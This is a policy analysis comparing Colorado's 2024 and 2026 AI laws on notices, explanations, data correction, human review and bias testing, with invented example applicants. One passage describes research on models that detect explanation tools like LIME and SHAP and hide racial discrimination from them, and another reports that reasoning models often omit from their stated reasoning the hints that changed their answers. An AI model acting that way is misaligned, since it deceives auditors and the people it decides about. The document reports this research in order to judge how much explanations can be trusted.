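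The deadlines rarely conflict. Suppose a bank receives a complete application on March 1 and refuses it on March 10. Its federal notice is due by March 31 and its Colorado disclosure by April 9, so a combined letter sent by March 31 meets both deadlines. The Act also excuses a creditor from any disclosure that federal law prohibits. The two systems are therefore mostly compatible on the reasons for a refusal, despite the complaints about conflicting laws that Law360 reported.

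The August draft creates a bigger problem by letting some companies send notices that don't describe the system's role or follow the draft's rule on principal reasons. Any company that must send a notice under either federal law complies with the Colorado disclosure requirement if its notice arrives within 30 days, tells people how to request details about the system, and explains their rights.

This makes little difference to the reasons a bank must give, because Regulation B already requires them, but it makes a large difference when a landlord or employer uses a consumer report. In the draft's example, an employer's software uses information from a consumer report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer owes the other 77 only a Fair Credit Reporting Act notice with Colorado's extra information, so they may never learn why they weren't picked.

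The Denver applicant could be in the same position. Her landlord bought the score from a screening company, so federal law probably requires a notice about the report. Under the shortcut, that notice would replace the description of the software's role and the reasons for her low score. To learn about the eviction filing, she might have to order her file from the screening company and guess which entry lowered her score.

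This part of the draft gives people less than the statute does. The statute lets only creditors rely on a federal notice, and only when that notice meets all of Colorado's requirements. The attorney general may write guidance on how the two sets of notices interact, but that probably doesn't include the power to excuse landlords and employers from describing the software's role. The difference may be an oversight, since someone thinking mainly of lenders could easily assume that every federal notice contains reasons.

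### Trade secrets

Both laws let companies withhold trade secrets, and both use the definition in Colorado's general trade secrets statute. Their trade secret provisions differ mostly in what a company must do when it withholds something.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to deployer | May withhold trade secrets, legally protected information and anything that would create a security risk | May protect trade secrets and legally protected information, but must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for consumer disclosures |
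| Deployer to consumer | May withhold trade secrets and legally protected information, but must tell the consumer and give a basis for withholding | The same, but without having to give a basis |
| Fraud prevention and similar programs | No similar exception in the consumer disclosure section | No explanation required where it would compromise programs that the law requires |

Dropping the requirement to state the "basis" for withholding information matters if a company overuses the exception. Under the 2024 Act, a landlord who withheld part of an explanation had to tell the applicant the basis for doing so. From 2027, the landlord may write only that it has withheld some information. The applicant can complain to the attorney general, but she has less information to put in the complaint.

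How much a company can properly withhold depends on the kind of explanation. The exact weights in a scoring formula may well be a trade secret, but it is much harder to argue that an applicant's own eviction filing, or the fact that it lowered her score, is one. Lenders have given such reasons for about half a century under a federal rule with no trade-secret exception, and they still keep their formulas private.

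Disclosing the scores is more disputed. The October draft treats a person's final score, rank or classification as personal data that a company must hand over when the person asks for their data. Crenshaw objected that scores often come from proprietary models and that people could use the scores to work out a model's logic. The Chamber would require companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the score.

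An applicant can't reconstruct a formula from one score. Organized fraudsters might get close by submitting thousands of slightly different applications and recording every result, but a company could limit repeated requests or watch for suspicious applications without hiding scores from everyone else.

Under the August draft, a company also violates the rules if it can't explain how its software influenced a decision, but a company that can explain it and claims a trade secret may be able to withhold part of the answer if it notifies the person. A landlord who doesn't understand the screening software may therefore be better off if the vendor claims that all of it is a trade secret. The draft limits this by requiring developers, such as the vendor, to work around their trade secrets, but it has no similar requirement for deployers, such as the landlord.

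### Are the reasons true, and do they help?

With a simple points system, finding the principal reasons is easy: the company looks at where the applicant lost the most points. Many newer models don't work that way, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. The Denver software might produce these scores for applicants who are otherwise alike:

| | Income of 3 times the rent | Income of 2.4 times the rent |
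|---|---|---|
| No eviction filing | 75 | 70 |
| Eviction filing | 65 | 54 |

The filing lowers the score by 10 points for someone with the higher income and by 16 points for someone with the lower one, and both numbers are correct. A common method, the Shapley value, averages the two. It attributes 13 points to the filing and 8 to the income, which add up to the 21 points between 75 and 54. Counting the effects one at a time makes the result depend on the order. If the filing is counted first, it accounts for 10 points and the income for 11. With 200 inputs, software has to estimate the averages, and different methods can rank the reasons differently.

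Laura Blattner and colleagues worked with the research group FinRegLab to test commercial explanation tools on lending models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably found features that drove the models' predictions for rejected applicants, but none was best for every purpose. This is fairly encouraging for rules like Colorado's because it suggests that a company can give usable reasons for even a complex model's decisions if it chooses its tool carefully and checks the results.

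A company that wants to hide its reasons can also fool some of these tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real data. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, feed a model many slightly altered records and measure how its outputs change. The altered records look a little unnatural, so the models could detect them and process them without using race. The explanations then pointed to harmless features, while the models kept discriminating on real people's records. Neither an applicant who received such an explanation nor an honest landlord who had bought the software would have reason to doubt it.

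Language models add another difficulty, because they can write a fluent reason for anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Those models are now old, and the study used exam questions rather than job applications. But the August draft requires the disclosed reason to be accurate, and an employer who asks a chatbot why it ranked someone low and pastes in the reply has not shown that it is. A better check would be to change the detail the chatbot cited in the application, run it again several times and see whether the ranking changes.

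There is less evidence on whether true explanations help people challenge decisions. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a loan-approval scenario and varied what the applicant received. Explanations improved people's view of how well the process informed them, and a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either view.

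These results are about how fair a process seems, not whether anyone gets a wrong decision reversed. A convincing letter could even discourage someone with good grounds from objecting. A more useful experiment for Colorado would put an error in each file, such as a stranger's eviction record, give each of the four explanations to a different group, and count how many people in each group find the error.

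## Notice, correction and human review

The 2024 Act gave people notice before a decision, the right to correct data, and an appeal to a human. The 2026 Act rewrote all three and dropped two smaller disclosures. The Colorado Attorney General's web page lists the right to correct data among the features of the new law, although the 2024 Act already included it.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
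| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person | A prominent public posting is enough |
| Right to opt out of profiling | The company had to mention it where it applied | No mention required |
| "You are dealing with AI" | Any AI system meant to interact with consumers | Nothing; a separate law covers some chatbots |
| Seeing one's own data | Only its type and source | Instructions for requesting the data itself |
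| Correcting data | Any incorrect personal data the system processed | Factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Appeal | Required, unless against the person's interest | No separate appeal |
| Human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Standard for the reviewer | None | Training, authority and independence from the output |

### Notice before the decision

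The 2024 Act required a deployer to tell each person directly, before a decision about them, that a high-risk system would make it or be a substantial factor in it. As enacted, the Act also required the notice to describe the system in plain language and give its purpose, the nature of the decision and the deployer's contact details. A deployer that couldn't notify someone directly had to use a method likely to reach them.

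The 2026 Act requires less information in the notice and makes the notice easier to give. A company must disclose that it uses covered ADMT and explain how to get more information. It can do this with a prominent public notice close to where the transaction happens, so the Denver landlord could put a link beside the "Apply" button on its website.

The change may matter little to someone applying online, since a link on the application page could work as well as another email. It matters more to people who have no reason to open an application page, such as existing tenants whom a landlord scores for lease renewal or employees ranked for promotion. The posting must be "reasonably accessible at points of consumer interaction", so a landlord should probably put it where tenants pay their rent online, but a tenant who pays by automatic transfer could still miss it.

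Neither Colorado law lets people refuse the software after reading the notice. California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from January 1, 2027, generally require businesses to either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that many systems fall outside those rules because California's privacy law covers only certain businesses.

### The right to opt out of profiling

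The Colorado Privacy Act already lets people opt out of profiling that a company uses for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about housing, education or credit. The 2024 Act required a deployer to tell people about this right where it applied. The 2026 Act drops that requirement but does not change the right itself.

The opt-out was never available for most decisions in this field, because the Privacy Act excludes job applicants, banks and many others. The attorney general's 2023 privacy rules also let a company refuse an opt-out if a human gives the data meaningful consideration and has authority to change the result. A student applying to a large private online course could perhaps opt out before the software ranked her, whereas the 2026 Act only lets her ask for a review after a rejection. The company must still describe the opt-out in its privacy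 notice, but she no longer gets a reminder when it would be useful.

The two laws now give overlapping rights under different definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum asked the Department of Law to align the definitions and streamline the rights. This would also help consumers, who can't be expected to know which law they are using.

### Talking to an AI

The 2024 Act separately required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The rule applied to any AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not it influenced an important decision, so it covered a shop's chat window and an airline's telephone agent as well as software that interviews job applicants.

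The 2026 Act has no such rule. The legislature passed a narrower one in the same month as part of HB 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. (Both laws created a § 6-1-1708, so a citation to that number may mean either chatbots or the exemptions for insurers and health care.) According to the attorney general's summary, operators of conversational AI services must:

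- disclose that users are interacting with AI and not a human
- estimate users' ages, and give minors privacy and account tools
- protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence
- have protocols for suicide and self-harm, and report to the attorney general every year.

Operators also can't present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) said in its statement of purpose for the August draft that the rules would clarify how operators must estimate ages and when an operator has willfully disregarded clear signs that a user is a minor.

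This law mostly addresses the dangers of long, personal conversations with a chatbot, and it exempts many of the routine bots that the 2024 rule covered. One exemption is for output on "a narrow and discrete topic". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives answering a billing question and scheduling an appointment as examples. A leasing assistant called "Megan" that only books apartment viewings may therefore no longer have to reveal that it is software.

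An employer that uses software to interview and score job applicants must give the 2026 Act's notice, because the score influences a consequential decision. But the notice only has to disclose that the employer uses covered ADMT, so an applicant could read it and still not realize that the interviewer is part of the system.

### Which data a person can correct

The 2024 Act gave a person an opportunity to correct any incorrect personal data that the system had processed, but no express right to see the data first. An applicant who learned only that the landlord used "eviction records" would have had to guess what was in them. The 2026 Act requires the deployer, on request, to explain how to obtain the data as well as how to correct it. The August draft would entitle an applicant to every specific piece of data used in the decision.

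The new right to correct covers data that is "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". It doesn't cover opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations", a term that neither the Act nor the draft's list of definitions explains.

These exceptions make sense because a correction has to be checked against a fact. A company can check whether an eviction filing concerns the applicant or someone else. But a score of 54 predicts whether she will pay her rent, so nobody can prove it false on the day the landlord refuses her. If companies had to change scores on request, every rejected applicant could demand a better one.

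She can still challenge a score by disputing the facts behind it. In the earlier example, the software gave her 54 points with an eviction filing and would have given her 70 without it. If the filing belongs to another woman with the same name, the landlord corrects the record. Under the August draft, "reconsideration" then means making the decision again with the right data and sending her the result. Her new score is 70, above the landlord's cut-off of 60.

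| Entry in her file | Can she have it corrected? |
|---|---|
| Another woman's eviction filing | Yes |
| Monthly income of $3,400 instead of $4,300 | Yes |
| A score of 54 | No, but correcting the facts may change it |
| A manager's note that she "seemed unreliable" | No |
| A prediction that she will move out within a year | No |
| The software's guess that she has three children, when she has none | Unclear |

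The last entry is unclear because the Act's exceptions don't mention inferences. The better reading is that she can correct it, because a guess about a present fact can be plainly wrong. A company might reply that any inference is a kind of prediction.

Proving an error should be fairly easy. Under the August draft, the applicant's word would be enough if the landlord got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it. The landlord would also have to suspend the refusal, "where possible", while it makes the correction.

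Correcting the landlord's copy of the data doesn't correct the data broker's, so the next landlord may buy the same mistake. The October draft would partly address this by giving a deployer that doesn't hold the relevant data 15 days to list every third party that does, with instructions for exercising rights with each. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that no company can trace every upstream vendor that quickly, and asked for 45 days and a duty to name only the direct supplier. The objection to tracing is reasonable, but the extra month is harder to justify if a company has to name only its direct supplier.

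A 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, reported to Congress under the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, suggests how useful a right to correct can be. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About 26% found at least one potentially material error, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. The credit score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. A rejected tenant in Colorado won't normally have the expert help these people had, but the errors were common enough that some people should find them even if only a modest number make requests.

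### When a company owes a human review

The 2024 Act required companies to offer an appeal in every case except where an appeal was against the person's own interest, for instance because a delay might endanger their life. The appeal had to include human review "if technically feasible". A human can nearly always read a file, so this condition would have excused few companies from human review, and they could not skip it because of expense alone.

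Under the 2026 Act, a company owes human review and reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the company can show that neither is commercially reasonable, it may owe a rejected applicant only the correction of her data. Under the 2024 Act, she would still have had some kind of appeal.

The cost of human review depends mostly on how many people ask for it. Suppose an employer rejects 5,000 applicants a year, and each review takes 45 minutes for an employee paid $40 an hour. If 4% of those applicants ask, the reviews take 150 hours and cost $6,000. If everyone asks, they take 3,750 hours and cost $150,000, roughly the work of two full-time employees.

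CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in July that attaching a right of review to every notification about "routine operational matters" would overwhelm companies and leave less time for people with serious grievances. It asked for a materiality threshold. The Act already has a partial one, since it excludes low-stakes decisions such as routine scheduling and limits reviews to adverse outcomes. CCIA's point has more force for companies that make thousands of borderline pricing decisions.

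The August draft lists seven factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable:

- the type of review
- the size of the harm
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the value of looking at the available evidence
- the company's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The company has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that a review is reasonable, unless the review is impossible or couldn't change the result. One of the draft's examples of such harm is the loss of a home. Rejected job applicants don't get this presumption unless a court regards work as a basic human need.

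Schools covered by FERPA, the federal law on student records, have a lighter duty. They can use their existing record and appeal procedures if these offer a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. FERPA lets students challenge inaccurate records but generally not a school's substantive judgments, so a rejected scholarship applicant may get a less thorough review than a rejected tenant.

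### What the review must involve

The 2024 Act didn't define human review, so a clerk who glanced at a score and clicked "confirm" might have met the requirement. The 2026 Act requires a reviewer who can approve, change or override the decision, is trained for the task, considers relevant and available primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

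"Primary evidence" is the most useful part of this definition. For the Denver applicant, it would include pay slips, bank statements and the eviction record itself, so a reviewer who read only the software's report would not have reviewed any primary evidence.

The attorney general's rules give the details, which were in Rule 7.7 of the August draft and moved to Rule 8.7 in October. The August text would require, where feasible, a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. Managers couldn't steer the reviewer or retaliate against them, and no ADMT could assist. The company would have to explain the result with reasons specific to the person's evidence. It also couldn't retaliate against people for using their rights, such as an employee who challenges a refused promotion.

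Seyfarth, which advises employers, described the result as "a staffed, documented process". Ogletree, another employment firm, emphasized the reviewer's independence and authority to override the software. Both descriptions are fair and explain why businesses objected.

Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only review by a trained individual with authority to override, and that Rule 8.7 is more prescriptive. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output and avoid defaulting to it. The Chamber's objection is stronger for details with no direct basis in the statute, such as the rule that the reviewer can't be a subordinate of the original decision-maker. An employer with six staff may have nobody else to do the review, although the phrase "whenever feasible" allows for that.

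The ban on assistance from ADMT may also prohibit less than it seems to. Because the Act doesn't count pure summarizing tools as ADMT, a reviewer could probably still have AI summarize a 200-page file, and could miss whatever the summary left out. The ban is hard to reconcile with another part of the August draft, which allows a review to consist of repairing the faulty software and rerunning it.

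In the draft's weakest example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, software refuses her application, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, this is enough because the system "functioned as expected". But the reviewer has looked at no primary evidence except perhaps the score, and has accepted the output because the system was designed to produce it. That comes close to the defaulting that the statute forbids.

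Timing is a more practical problem. Staney reports that the adopted text, which was not yet final in early December, gives a company 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 to finish the review. The text also keeps the ban on AI assistance. If the landlord refuses the Denver applicant on March 1, it can wait until March 31 to send the disclosure. If she asks for a review the next day, the answer is due by May 16, eleven weeks after the refusal. The August draft would suspend the refusal during the review "where possible", but few landlords will keep an apartment empty for that long. A reversal would help her if the landlord has another apartment, but it would help more for a tenant seeking to renew a lease, who may still be living in the apartment.

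### Do companies give notice?

The best evidence comes from New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, which requires notices as well as bias audits. Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool. They can do this by mail or email, in the job posting, or on their website's careers page, so New York also allows a public posting.

*Null Compliance* found 13 notices among 391 employers, or about 3%. Some of the other employers may have emailed notices to candidates or used no covered tool, but a candidate who looked where the law allows employers to post notices would nearly always have found none.

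The state comptroller's December 2025 audit shows why this went largely unpunished. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints and received two in two years. When auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, staff sent about three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. People who never receive a notice are unlikely to complain that it is missing, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

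Colorado's law is stronger than New York's in some ways. Its maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, against $1,500 in New York. New York's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment. Colorado's rules presume that a score mattered if the decision-maker reviewed it. But Colorado's attorney general, like New York, will depend mainly on complaints, and companies will get time to cure many first violations.

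### Do people read notices and use their rights?

Few people open optional legal text. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households on the sites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child. Nearly all agreed, and 98% didn't notice the clause.

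More people will probably read a one-line notice beside an application form than a license agreement, because the notice is much shorter. The studies give more reason to doubt that people will read the page it links to, which will contain the useful information. They are less relevant to the letter that follows a refusal, because someone who has just been turned down for an apartment has a reason to read it.

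A notice can also change how applicants behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Jonas Goergen and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional than people who expected a human. This may help or hurt applicants, depending on whether they guess correctly what the software rewards, which neither Colorado law requires the notice to describe.

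Health insurance offers better evidence on appeals, because insurers have to count them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health policy research group KFF, found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals by private Medicare plans. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. The share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the figures suggest that many people with good cases never do.

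Losses at each step multiply. Suppose landlords and employers wrongly refuse 1,000 people, 60% of them receive the required letter, and half of those read and understand it. If 12% of the readers ask for a review and 80% of the reviews succeed, about 29 people get a different decision. The first two percentages are invented, and the other two come roughly from the Medicare figures. Doubling the share of readers who ask for a review would raise the total to about 58, while perfect reviewers would raise it only to 36.

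### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

The Medicare figures may overstate how well appeals would work in hiring and housing. Doctors often file Medicare appeals and add medical evidence, while a job applicant may have nothing to show the reviewer except the résumé the software has already scored.

People often follow a recommendation even when it is biased. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI favored one racial group, they favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody had complained about their choices. Reviewers under the 2026 Act should be more careful because they know that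 someone disputes the result.

Experience alone doesn't stop reviewers from relying too much on software. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested 181 professional recruiters. Those who received better AI advice put in less effort and judged candidates less accurately than those who received worse advice, because they trusted the advice more. So Colorado reviewers may need the most encouragement to look closely where the software is usually right.

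Human review has had mixed results in real offices. Poland's employment service used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. They had little time and had to justify any change. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-welfare workers some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. The workers had other information about each family, which the Washington participants mostly lacked about their candidates.

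That difference supports Colorado's requirement that reviewers consider primary evidence. It also makes the store-card example look worse, because a reviewer who checks only whether the software worked has no independent information that could reveal a mistake.

Extra work can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. The August draft partly avoids this by requiring a written justification whether the reviewer approves, changes or overrides the output. Overriding may still create more work afterward, since someone has to arrange an apartment or interview for the applicant.

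The draft would also require a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer". In a comment published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers actually considered. This would be a better test, since a file can contain pay slips that nobody opened. Companies could keep this record cheaply by having reviewers note which documents changed or confirmed their view.

Another inexpensive safeguard is to have the reviewer read the evidence and write down a provisional answer before seeing the score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar techniques on 199 people. The techniques reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than adding explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Neither the 2026 Act nor the August draft requires reviewers to work in this order,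 so companies would have to adopt it voluntarily, and their staff would probably dislike it.

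## What the change means for four people

Four invented people show how the two laws differ in practice:

- **Owen** applies for a bookkeeping job at a 30-person accounting firm in Pueblo. A résumé ranker places him 41st of 60 applicants.
- **Denise** is one of the 380 women whom the Aurora warehouse employer's tool rejected.
- **Paula** is the Denver renter whose file contains another woman's eviction record.
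- **Walter** has heart failure. His hospital uses software to rank patients for a program of home nursing visits, and he ranks too low to get a place.

The table shows what each law, as written, required before the decision. Because of the court order in xAI's lawsuit, nobody has enforced the duties in the 2024 column.

| Person | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Best placed to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
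| Owen | Reasonable care, direct notice | Posted notice | Owen |
| Denise | Reasonable care, risk program, impact assessment, yearly review, website statement, direct notice | Posted notice | The employer or the developer |
| Paula | The same as for Denise | Posted notice | Paula |
| Walter | The same as for Denise, if the ranking was a substantial factor | General notice about "advanced technologies" | The hospital or the developer |

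### Owen and the small firm

The ranker misread the two-column layout of Owen's résumé and recorded two years of experience instead of twelve. A partner opened the top ten applications and rejected everyone else.

Under the 2024 Act, a firm this small could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the yearly review. One condition was that it give consumers access to any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied, so Owen might have been able to read an analysis of the ranker's bias. Denise had no similar right, because a large employer had to show its assessments only to the attorney general. But developers didn't have to write a full assessment for their customers, and many would probably have supplied a model card instead.

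The 2024 Act also required the firm to give Owen the principal reason for the rejection, presumably his lack of experience, and he would have seen at once that it was wrong. Under the text of the 2026 Act, the firm could send a letter explaining only that software ranked the applications and a partner read the top ten. Owen would then have to ask for his data, notice the mistake and request a correction. The August draft rules would make this easier by requiring specific reasons, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026).

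Owen should be able to get a human review. If ten rejected applicants asked for one and each review took 45 minutes, the firm would spend seven and a half hours, which it could hardly call commercially unreasonable. A reviewer who opens his résumé will see twelve years of work, but the firm may have filled the job by then.

If the ranker also disfavored older applicants, neither Owen nor the firm could tell from 60 applications. The developer has results from many firms and could find the pattern, but from 2027 no Colorado law will specifically require it to look for one.

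### Denise and the warehouse tool

Denise left work for three years to look after her children, and the tool marked her down for the gap. Her data are accurate, so the right to correction doesn't help her.

She can ask for a human review under either law. A good reviewer would consider whether a gap in her work history matters for a warehouse job. But a reviewer who shares the employer's preference for unbroken employment could study her file, reject her again and still comply, because the 2026 Act regulates how the review works but not which criteria the employer uses.

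Even successful reviews would leave most of the problem unsolved. If 12% of the rejected men and women asked for a review and 80% of those reviews succeeded, roughly the rates for Medicare appeals, about 36 women and 29 men would gain interviews. The ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's would rise from 0.60 to 0.68, and 344 women would still have no interview.

The 2024 Act required a yearly review whether or not Denise complained. If the employer had found the gap penalty and dropped it, later applicants would have benefited without asking. From 2027, the figures for men and women will probably come out only if someone files a charge or sues, and Denise's letter is unlikely to give her a reason to do either.

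### Paula and the wrong court record

The 2024 Act's risk duties probably wouldn't have helped Paula. They were meant to prevent discrimination, and a landlord's screening could pass every group at the same rate while still rejecting some applicants because of other people's records. A thorough assessment might have shown that matching people by name alone causes more mistakes with common surnames, which could affect Latino renters more than others, but few landlords would have looked that closely.

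The explanation required by the 2024 Act would have helped her more. The landlord's letter had to give the reasons and the type and source of the data, so she would have learned about the eviction record without asking. Under the 2026 Act she has to request the data, but once she does, she is better off than under the 2024 Act because she can get the record itself and a review by someone who has to look at the evidence.

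Her best remedy may be the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. It allows her to dispute the record with the screening company, which normally has 30 days to investigate. She can also sue the company if it failed to use reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate.

### Walter and the hospital

The software at Walter's hospital predicts how much each patient will cost the hospital next year and puts the most expensive patients first. Walter has avoided doctors because he can't afford to miss work, so his predicted cost is low, which makes him look healthy.

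In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used program of this kind rated Black patients as needing less help than equally sick white patients, because hospitals spent less on the Black patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could find the disparity only because a large hospital had given them its records.

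The 2024 Act probably applied to Walter's hospital, since the Act's exemption for health-care recommendations didn't cover high-risk systems. The hospital would have had to assess the software, tell Walter why he didn't get a place and, in most cases, let him appeal. It might have claimed another exemption by arguing that the software met equivalent federal standards for health technology.

From 2027, the hospital will only have to give Walter a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Hospitals can include this in their other notices about patients' rights, so it may be a line in the papers he signs at admission. The 2026 Act gives him no right to an explanation of the ranking or to a review. HIPAA lets him see his medical record and ask for corrections, but he would first have to suspect that a ranking had affected his care.

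The software company is largely exempt too. If it handles patient data for the hospital, it is normally a "business associate" under HIPAA, and the 2026 Act then doesn't require it to tell the hospital about the software's known limitations. A Coloradan treated by an out-of-state telehealth clinic that does business in Colorado would have more rights than Walter, because the provider exemption covers only providers operating from a location in Colorado.

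Walter could still bring a discrimination claim if he belonged to a group that the software disadvantaged, and the 2026 Act's liability section applies to hospitals. But whether Colorado's public accommodations law covers disparate impact is unsettled, and his low rank may have nothing to do with a protected trait.

Some groups that represent patients accepted this arrangement. The Colorado Consumer Health Initiative and the state's chapter of the American College of Emergency Physicians supported the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's minutes of the May 5 hearing. The minutes don't record their reasons.

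### The argument that notice is not enough

On the day Governor Polis signed the bill, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticized the loss of "important safety and testing requirements". It also objected that consumers' remaining rights are limited, that many likely users of the technology are exempt, and that individuals can't sue.

The objection about lawsuits applies equally to the 2024 Act, which didn't let individuals sue either. The objection about testing is more important. EPIC's statement didn't explain why notices can't replace testing, but the argument can be set out in three steps:

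- Bias against a group shows only in the results of many people.
- The individuals whom it harms don't have those results.
- Nobody else now has to look at them.

If all three are true, a person can receive every notice the 2026 Act requires and still have no way to find out that a tool is biased.

Bias against a group usually appears only in the results of many people, but a single case can be enough to show it, as in D.K.'s complaint against Intuit. A letter that cites an applicant's age reveals the problem immediately.

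People can also discover bias by changing one detail and trying again. At the bill signing, Senate President James Coleman said he had applied for a job and heard nothing, then applied two weeks later as "James, not Rashad" and got it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). With a human employer, one such result might be a coincidence. Software that always gives the same answer to the same input is easier to test, because a different score for an otherwise identical résumé shows that the name mattered.

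Denise could use the same method to learn that the tool penalizes gaps, but not that the penalty falls mainly on women. For that she would need to know how many men and women have gaps, or how many of each the tool rejects. So the claim holds for her and for the patients in Obermeyer's study, where a rule that looked neutral had an unequal effect.

**Individuals nearly always lack the data.** Rejected applicants could in theory pool their results online, and the 2026 Act makes this a little easier by letting them find out which product an employer used. But at the Aurora tool's interview rates, they would need about 130 men and 130 women to have a good chance of detecting the difference between men's and women's rates. The group would also have to include successful applicants in the right proportion, and people who got interviews have little reason to join.

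Individuals don't have the data in a company's records when they are deciding whether to complain, though a court or the Civil Rights Division can obtain those records later.

Some companies still have to check their algorithms under other rules. Colorado insurers must check theirs for unfair discrimination, a few large companies must assess profiling under the Colorado Privacy Act, and an employer that hires in New York City may need an audit there. Under the 1978 federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, employers with more than 100 workers were also supposed to check their selection rates each year. But the guidelines are not a statute, and in 2025 the federal agency most likely to ask for the results stopped pursuing cases based only on disparate impact.

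Health care has a partial substitute too. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools that use traits such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Walter's software uses costs instead, so the hospital could easily have overlooked it even while following the rule carefully.

The claim is close to true for most employers and landlords in Colorado. No state law will normally require them to compare results between groups, and the remaining federal pressure is weak.

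The argument also assumes that the 2024 duties would have worked. A company could have written a superficial assessment, but the 2024 Act still required someone at the company to ask whether the system was causing discrimination. The 2026 Act has no such requirement. The critics are right on the narrower point that notices can't replace risk duties where a tool is biased against a group. Better notices would have helped Owen and Paula, but they wouldn't help most of the women in Denise's position.

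The model Colorado chose explains this. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* described the working group's March draft as a move from governance duties resembling the European Union's AI Act to disclosure rules more like state privacy laws. Privacy laws give people rights over their own data, but Denise's problem is how the tool weighs her data, which is correct.

### The argument for the 2026 Act

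Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez told CBS News that his first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of" his time. He called AI a great tool and said he had never wanted to hurt it. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, reported that the industry was concerned the 2024 Act would impose significant costs and cause technology companies to avoid Colorado. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) described the new law as focused on transparency and "enhanced consumer rights".

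The case for the change has four main parts.

Neither the old duties nor the 2026 Act has been tested, and the court order covers both. Nobody can show that the old duties would have reduced discrimination, and defenders of the 2026 Act can reasonably argue that it was worth giving up duties on paper for rights that people might actually use.

A law that attracts less opposition may last longer. EPIC acknowledged that the 2026 Act removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged and might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Consumers may be better off with a weaker law that eventually applies to them if a stronger one never would.

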